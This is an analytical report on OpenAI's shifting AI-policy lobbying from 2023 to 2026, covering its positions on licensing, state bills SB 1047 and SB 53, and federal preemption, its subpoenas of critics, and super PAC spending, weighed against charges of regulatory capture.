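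In return, those that joined would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, which Newsom had vetoed almost six months earlier. He said part of the incentive to join should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be far worse than federal review (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the submission that preemption would take an act of Congress, so the White House could not grant the request alone.

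This was a change of position. At a 2023 hearing, Altman had asked for compulsory tests, outside audits and a licence that the government could withdraw. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether people harmed by AI could sue its maker, Altman said companies should have "clear responsibility". Now OpenAI wanted voluntary tests and less liability. It still wanted Washington, rather than the states, to set AI policy, but it no longer asked for binding federal safety rules.

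Fortune (2025) and Axios both drew the contrast with 2023 at the time. Lehane did not deny it, and told Axios that the global conversation had changed, that the biggest risk might be "missing out on the opportunity", and that companies like OpenAI had become comfortable with how they released their products. His defence is coherent, since people may change their minds as they learn more about a technology. But it rests partly on the company's own judgment that it was being responsible, which outside audits would have checked.

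OpenAI did ask for binding rules in one area, exports. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule divided countries into three tiers for access to advanced American AI technology. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but put more countries in the top one and remove its limits on computing power. China would still be denied access, and the United States would coordinate a global ban on Chinese AI equipment such as Huawei's chips. OpenAI would have gained customers from the looser rules, and the strict ones would have restricted mainly its Chinese rivals. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was scrapping the rule.

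On copyright, the company asked the government to protect AI developers' ability to train models on copyrighted works under fair use, which allows some uses without the owner's permission. It called this "a matter of national security" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*, 2025). Lehane argued that Chinese developers probably already had the same data, so restrictions would handicap American companies and do little for authors. The request served OpenAI's commercial interests, but it has little bearing on the inconsistency charge, because Altman's 2023 licensing plan was about safety.

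### Altman's second testimony and the moratorium, May to July 2025

In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again and argued against making companies get government approval before they release a model. Lapowsky writes that Altman has "since walked back" his support for licensing. In 2023 he had told Hirono that he wanted licences only for future systems close to AGI. OpenAI's March 2025 submission described the American AI industry as approaching AGI, so by the company's own account the conditions for licensing were closer than when Altman proposed it.

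OpenAI (2025) later cited the May testimony as evidence that it "has consistently argued" for consistent federal guidelines. The company did keep asking for national rules, but it stopped asking for the licence at the core of Altman's original proposal.

Congress was meanwhile considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's large spending bill. States that kept regulating AI would have lost federal broadband funding. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, Minkin's analysis for the political reform group Issue One, attributes the push to "Big Tech" and lists OpenAI among eight companies that spent heavily on lobbying in those months. This shows what the industry wanted, but not that OpenAI asked for the moratorium.

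OpenAI's written request was narrower than the moratorium. In the preemption section of its March submission, it sought relief from state rules on frontier model security for companies that joined the federal scheme. That section did not mention a ten-year ban or broadband money. Still, Lehane had asked the government to "guarantee" that state legislation would not undermine America's lead in AI, and a moratorium would have done that more thoroughly than his plan. Congress removed the provision after opposition from civil society groups and some lawmakers.

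### The letter to Newsom and SB 53, August to September 2025

In 2025, California lawmakers took up SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener based on recommendations from experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the new bill narrower than SB 1047 and "light-touch". The largest developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report for each model, but the state would not set standards for the protocols. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, says the bill as passed also required reports of the most critical safety incidents and protected whistleblowers.

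On 11 August, while the bill was before the legislature, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to harmonise California's rules with federal and international ones. Under his proposal, the state would treat a frontier developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with the federal agency that tests models.

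Lehane argued that duplicate rules waste effort and that a state cannot run tests that depend on secret information. He also wanted California to exempt smaller developers, much as Altman had in 2023. These points are reasonable, but the two routes he offered were unequal. By his own account, the European code created requirements similar to many that California was considering. A federal agreement might contain only what the company and the agency had negotiated. Under his proposal, a developer could have satisfied California by signing the weaker of the two, even if it then broke the terms.

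The European option was also an odd choice, because in March Lehane had complained that some state bills copied the EU's regulation of AI. Five months later he cited an EU code as a reason to excuse companies from state requirements. Both positions would have left OpenAI with fewer obligations to California.

Lehane did not name SB 53 in his August letter or say whether OpenAI supported it. The legislature passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it that month. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a safety group that supported the bill, wrote that he "laughed out loud" when he saw this. Calvin was a party to the dispute, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him, and he maintains that the company worked consistently to weaken the bill. The August letter supports his account, because the changes Lehane requested would have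 given large developers a way around the state's own requirements. The letter contains no proposals to strengthen the bill, though OpenAI may have made some elsewhere.

### "Reverse federalism", 2026

With Congress deadlocked, Lehane turned to the states. In a 2026 Politico interview, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, he described a plan to get large states to pass matching AI safety laws that would together act as a national standard, which he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that went beyond the California and New York laws by requiring outside audits, which pleasantly surprised Calvin. Altman had proposed such audits in 2023, and SB 1047 had included them. By September the company had also asked for mandatory federal rules and urged California to toughen a law it had once fought, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules.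 It is about the venue* (2026). A super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund was still spending heavily to get Congress to override state AI laws.

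## What insiders, critics and defenders say

OpenAI's letters and testimony show what the company asked for, but they do not establish why it asked or whether officials who agreed were persuaded or pressured. The evidence on those questions comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer: former employees, campaigners the company has fought, competitors, and OpenAI's own executives.

### Two opposite charges of capture

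In 2023, critics who warned of regulatory capture, including Schaake in her concern about licensing, thought OpenAI wanted too much regulation. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that strict rules can benefit established companies by keeping newcomers out. A large developer can afford the tests and lawyers that a licence requires, but a start-up may not be able to. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, would be especially hard to license because their developers lose control of them on release.

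Many of the companies and executives who warned of capture that year also had something to gain. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, question the sincerity of some industry accusations of capture and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's Yann LeCun and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. All three had commercial reasons to oppose licensing. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and people can make it without accusing anyone of bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, warns of capture but adds that it need not involve corruption.

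From 2024, critics mainly charged that OpenAI wanted too little regulation. Saunders and Kokotajlo made this charge over SB 1047, and Calvin did so over SB 53. Perrigo (2023) had made an early version of it about Europe in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents to show that the company had lobbied to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. The article appeared in June 2023, five weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licensing and ten months before Lehane joined.

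Both charges can be true, since a company may welcome rules that burden its competitors and resist rules that burden itself. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. But Altman in 2023 and Lehane in 2025 both asked for lighter treatment of small developers. Those requests are hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out start-ups, but they are compatible with a plan to slow down a large open-model developer such as Meta.

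### What would count as capture

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both parts are necessary, so it isn't capture when a company merely meets with a senator, or when the senator then changes a bill because the company's argument is sound. Evidence of capture would include an exemption that OpenAI drafted, records showing that officials accepted it without checking the company's claims or for the sake of donations or future jobs, and independent grounds for thinking that the public was worse off.

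By this standard, OpenAI's licensing proposal did not lead to capture, because Congress never created the agency. OpenAI also wanted SB 1047 vetoed, and Newsom vetoed it, but his published reasons were mostly different from the company's. People still disagree about whether the bill would have served the public.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts in the European Union and the United Kingdom. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, asked what they would add, and asked which mattered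 most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics and their funding | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to disclose or withhold | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
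| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting included arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Lehane made that argument to the White House a year later. One European researcher cited OpenAI as an example of information management because it had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Most interviewees worried more about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors. An economist at a think tank thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This is some evidence against the 2023 accusation, at least for the most advanced models, because computing costs already keep most newcomers out.

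Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. The study has clear limits as evidence about OpenAI because it covers the whole industry, the researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and the counts measure how many experts thought a channel of influence was important, not how well it worked. The interviews also took place before Lehane arrived. Only four interviewees then considered donations and gifts an important channel, and a fifth expected them to become one.

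### Accounts from inside OpenAI

Lapowsky's profile of Lehane, published by the news site Transformer in March 2026, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI's staff saw the change in its policy team. Its 18 sources include former OpenAI employees, former colleagues of Lehane and lawmakers. But nearly everything about the mood inside the company seems to come from one former employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation.

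A former employee described the earlier policy staff as high-minded intellectuals who took OpenAI's mission seriously. When *The New Yorker* described Lehane's work for the crypto industry in October 2024, colleagues who hadn't known his history were stunned, and the former employee remembered thinking, "Why are we employing this guy?" Some longtime staff regarded SB 1047 as a fairly light measure. The former employee said that the policy team had become "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported", and that Lehane's growing influence had contributed to some safety-focused colleagues' decisions to leave.

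Named sources support some of this account. Miles Brundage, a longtime policy researcher, left in October 2024 and wrote that the limits on what he could publish had "become too much". Tom Cunningham, who worked on economic research, wrote in a farewell message that his team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. These statements suggest tension between research and policy work, but Lapowsky quotes neither man blaming Lehane, so the claim that he drove people out depends on the anonymous source. Bourgeois replied for OpenAI that the company relies on technical input in forming its positions and that Lehane had pushed to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former Commerce Department chief economist.

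Another anonymous source, a friend and former colleague, summed up Lehane's attitude to nonprofits with rich backers as "I'm gonna fucking sue". These are the friend's words and do not show that Lehane ordered any legal action. Better evidence of his approach is a talk at Amherst College, where he said that opponents should not be able to attack "without having to pay some type of price", which should at least include public exposure of their motives and backers.

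In 2025 Common Sense Media, a child safety group, proposed a California ballot measure on AI and children. OpenAI then introduced a less extensive competing measure, and Bourgeois confirmed for the company that Lehane led that decision. Common Sense called it a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo", but the two sides later agreed on a joint measure that would require age checks and other safeguards. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, now praises Lehane's commitment to children. Steyer has known Lehane for years and is OpenAI's partner on the measure, so he is hardly neutral. OpenAI first used a weaker proposal as leverage, but it ended up supporting binding state rules.

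### The subpoenas

OpenAI's treatment of small nonprofits led to the most serious accusation of intimidation. Elon Musk, an estranged co-founder, was suing the company over its original nonprofit mission and governance. Encode, which had three full-time employees, filed a brief supporting some of his arguments while campaigning for SB 53. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's Nathan Calvin at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company also subpoenaed Encode itself.

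OpenAI wanted any documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode and any communications with him or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to an article quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post highly critical of the company. Calvin said no such documents existed.

Accounts differ on what the subpoena demanded about SB 53. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reports that OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications on the bill. Lapowsky describes a narrower request for Calvin's communications with Musk, including any about the bill. The narrower request would be clearly relevant to a lawsuit against Musk, while the broader one would have given OpenAI a view of its opponents' strategy while the legislature was still considering the bill.

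OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company had instead asked, in effect, for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that Encode's support for Musk and incomplete disclosure of its funding raised "legitimate questions", and that subpoenas were routine in litigation. OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, was in charge of the subpoenas. No public evidence contradicts this, although the subpoenas fit the approach Lehane described at Amherst.

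Kwon had some reason to ask about Encode's funding, because Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded in the past. (The institute has also funded the publisher of Transformer, as Lapowsky discloses.) But this would not justify searching Calvin's communications about a bill. Encode refused to hand anything over, and Calvin said in October that he had heard nothing since. If OpenAI had badly needed the documents, it could have asked a court to enforce its demand.

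Some criticism came from people who knew OpenAI well. Helen Toner, a former board member, condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work, though she had resigned after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

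Calvin's charge, if true, would be serious, but it would not amount to capture, because the pressure was on critics rather than officials. The pressure also did not stop SB 53, which became law the following month.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future put pressure on politicians directly. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC network launched with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm had disagreed with OpenAI about licensing in 2023, but by 2025 it and Brockman were funding the same campaign against a patchwork of state AI rules.

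Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo. The Revolving Door Project now puts his donations at $50 million or more, which would fit a second $25 million gift in 2026. It also says OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz executives jointly founded the group. Lapowsky is more cautious, reporting only that Lehane had input at the launch and, citing The Information, that he gives the group informal advice.

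Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. The group opposed his original bill but accepted a modified version, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. It still ran advertisements attacking his past work at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the group's donors. Bores told Lapowsky that the early, public threat was meant "to try to scare anyone else from taking action".

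New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote the bill to resemble SB 53 before signing it in December 2025, and Lehane praised her for harmonising the two laws. This is one of the stronger possible examples of regulatory capture in the record, because a large developer got a rule closer to the one it preferred while an industry group was openly threatening the bill's sponsor. But the timing doesn't show why Hochul acted. She may have wanted two large states to have the same rules, and New York still got a binding law.

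Josh Vlasto, one of the group's leaders, defended the campaign by saying that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds were spending millions to elect Bores. This was largely true. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a rival network that supported Bores, though the network's leader, Brad Carson, said it had already raised $30 million elsewhere.

OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future on 1 June 2026, three weeks before the primary. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* said that OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". The statement does not mention Lehane, but it says employees may advise political organisations in their own time, which could cover his reported role. The claim of no visibility is hard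 to accept at face value if the head of OpenAI's political work was advising the group. OpenAI did not pay for the group's campaign against Bores, but two of the company's most senior executives had reported links to the group.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Fortune (2026) put pro-safety super PACs' spending for Bores at $19 million and Leading the Future's spending against him at $8 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million to support Lasher. More AI money supported Bores than opposed him, so the result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's advertisements decided the race. The group also did not gain an ally in Lasher, who had supported the RAISE Act and said on election night that he would not be "taking my cues" from either AI company.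 Other legislators may still have noticed the political risk of sponsoring an AI bill, but that effect is hard to measure.

### The case for ordinary engagement

In 2024, Makanju said OpenAI was not out to "quash regulations" or maximise profit. That assurance became less persuasive that December, when the company announced plans to restructure as a for-profit.

Another defence, which does not depend on trusting the company's motives, is that lawmakers need technical knowledge and much of it is inside the companies they want to regulate. Officials were seeking out OpenAI when it had only three policy staff. A legislature that refused to hear from developers could easily write rules that are unworkable or miss the real dangers. For this reason, Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

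Companies' advice to regulators often serves their own interests. During talks on the EU's AI Act, OpenAI opposed giving regulators access to pre-training data, the material from which a model first learns. According to Computing, the company believed that the data used later to adapt a model to specific tasks was a better guide to risk. That may be right, but OpenAI's position would also have kept some of its most sensitive information private. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, describes a general problem in which officials who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. Governments should keep listening to companies, but they need their own experts to check such claims.

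OpenAI also has a First Amendment right to petition the government, as unions and charities do. Few of its critics think lobbying is illegitimate in itself. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory safety rules, wrote that industry "should absolutely have a seat at the table" because it can help lawmakers avoid needless burdens. It objected that large technology companies were trying to block every mandatory safeguard instead of improving them. That overstates OpenAI's opposition, since the company later endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois, but it is a fair criticism of its position on SB 1047, because Kwon's letter offered no amendments. Encode and the Midas Project have the same right to petition, and a demand for records of their contacts with lawmakers could discourage them from using it.

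Defenders can also point out that OpenAI spends a small fraction of what Meta does on lobbying, which makes it harder to argue that the company is buying influence over its regulators.

But a company can spend little on lobbying and still have a lot of influence. The totals leave out Altman's 2023 tour of Congress and the Brockmans' donations. Agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts most often named to Wei and colleagues, can cost very little when lawmakers are eager to meet the head of a famous company. Spending totals are an even poorer guide to a company's aims. Anthropic reported spending slightly more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in 2025, and the following year it helped fund the campaign for Bores while OpenAI's president helped fund the one against him.
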